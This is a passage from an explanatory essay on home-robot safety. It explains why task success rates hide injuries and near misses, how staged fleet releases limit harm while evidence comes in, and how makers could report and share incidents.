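A success rate counts how often the robot reached its goal, but not what else happened on the way or what happened when it failed:

| | Nobody is hurt | Somebody is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| The task succeeds | The soup arrives at the table | The soup arrives, but the robot's wheel has rolled over a toddler's fingers |
| The task fails | The robot stops in the kitchen with the soup | The soup spills on a child |

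A success rate is calculated from the row totals, whereas safety depends on the right-hand column. Figure's 183 failures, for example, could include both a towel that missed the basket and an attempt that somebody stopped because it was becoming dangerous, and the 56% doesn't distinguish between them.

A robot can become more successful at a task while also harming people more often. Suppose one robot delivers soup successfully 56% of the time and stops safely the rest of the time. Another succeeds 99% of the time but scalds somebody once in 1,000 deliveries. At three deliveries a day, the second robot scalds somebody about once a year. It would still rank higher on success rate, and a family would probably use it more often.

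*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) studies how people judge whether to let a robot do a task in their home. In one example, participants read that a robot had poured milk successfully in three of five attempts, and that it had once knocked the carton over and could not pick it up again. The description of the failure is more useful for safety than the success rate, because the same mistake with a kettle could burn someone. The success rate is also very uncertain, because with only five attempts the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

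Epoch AI, a research organisation, assesses robots on their success rates, their speed, how well they cope with new surroundings and the ways they fail. A safety test would also count every injury, near miss and time a person stepped in, including during successful attempts. It would be run with people in the room, or at least with crash-test dummies that move like people.

### Releasing robots in stages

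A maker can't collect 3 million operating hours before selling any robots, so most of the evidence will come from use in customers' homes. Releasing the robots in stages limits how many people get hurt while the evidence comes in. Suppose a new robot has a defect that causes one serious injury per 10,000 hours. With 100 robots working two hours a day, the first injury happens after 50 days on average. With 10,000 robots, it causes two injuries a day. If the maker needs a week to find the cause and switch off the faulty function, the large fleet will cause about 14 more injuries in that time, and the small one probably none.

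But a small first stage proves little. After six months without an injury, those 100 robots have worked about 36,500 hours, which shows only that the rate is below one injury per 12,000 hours. If the maker then expands to 1,000 robots and the true rate is just under this limit, someone gets hurt every six days on average. The maker should therefore expand gradually and be ready to go back a stage.

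*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* predicts that robots will spread as robotaxis have, with companies extending each operating domain only as they gather evidence of safety. Robotaxis now provide hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week within restricted domains. Companies could likewise introduce home robots one operating domain at a time, starting with homes where only adults live. However, a million hours of operation around adults would provide very little evidence about safety around toddlers, so companies would need to start with a small fleet again when they first place robots in homes with small children. According to Market Business News, 1X's published plan has stages by country and type of payment, which limit the number of robots but don't depend on who lives in the home.

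### Reporting incidents and sharing them

Home robots are consumer products, so their makers already have some reporting duties. EU product safety law requires makers to notify the authorities when a product kills or seriously injures someone. American law requires them to report defects that could create a substantial risk of injury. But these reports don't usually include the total hours worked by all robots of that model, so nobody can calculate an accident rate from them. They also leave out near misses, such as a robot braking a hand's width from a child.

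Automated cars have a more specific reporting system. Since 2021, American road safety regulators have required companies to report certain crashes involving these vehicles, and the regulators publish the data. An equivalent for service robots would have to record the software version, the task, the object, the people in the room and whether a remote operator was in control. The robot's logs already contain most of this.

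Makers could also share their incidents in a common database, but they couldn't simply add up their hours, because their robots differ. If five makers each record 600,000 hours without an injury, the average rate across all five is below one injury per million hours. One maker's robot could still cause up to five injuries per million hours, because its own record only rules out higher rates.

Makers can share kinds of events more easily than rates. A lamp cord that pulls a pitcher off a table is a danger for any robot with an arm. Once one maker has reported it, the others can test for it before it happens in their customers' homes. Sharing would also show which events are really rare. If ten makers have each seen a certain event once, each counts it as a one-off, but a common database would list ten occurrences.

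Robot makers have reasons not to share detailed incident reports. Such a report can help an injured family's lawyer or a competitor, and a company that reports every near miss may look more dangerous than one that reports none. Families may also object, because a useful report has to describe who was at home and what they were doing.
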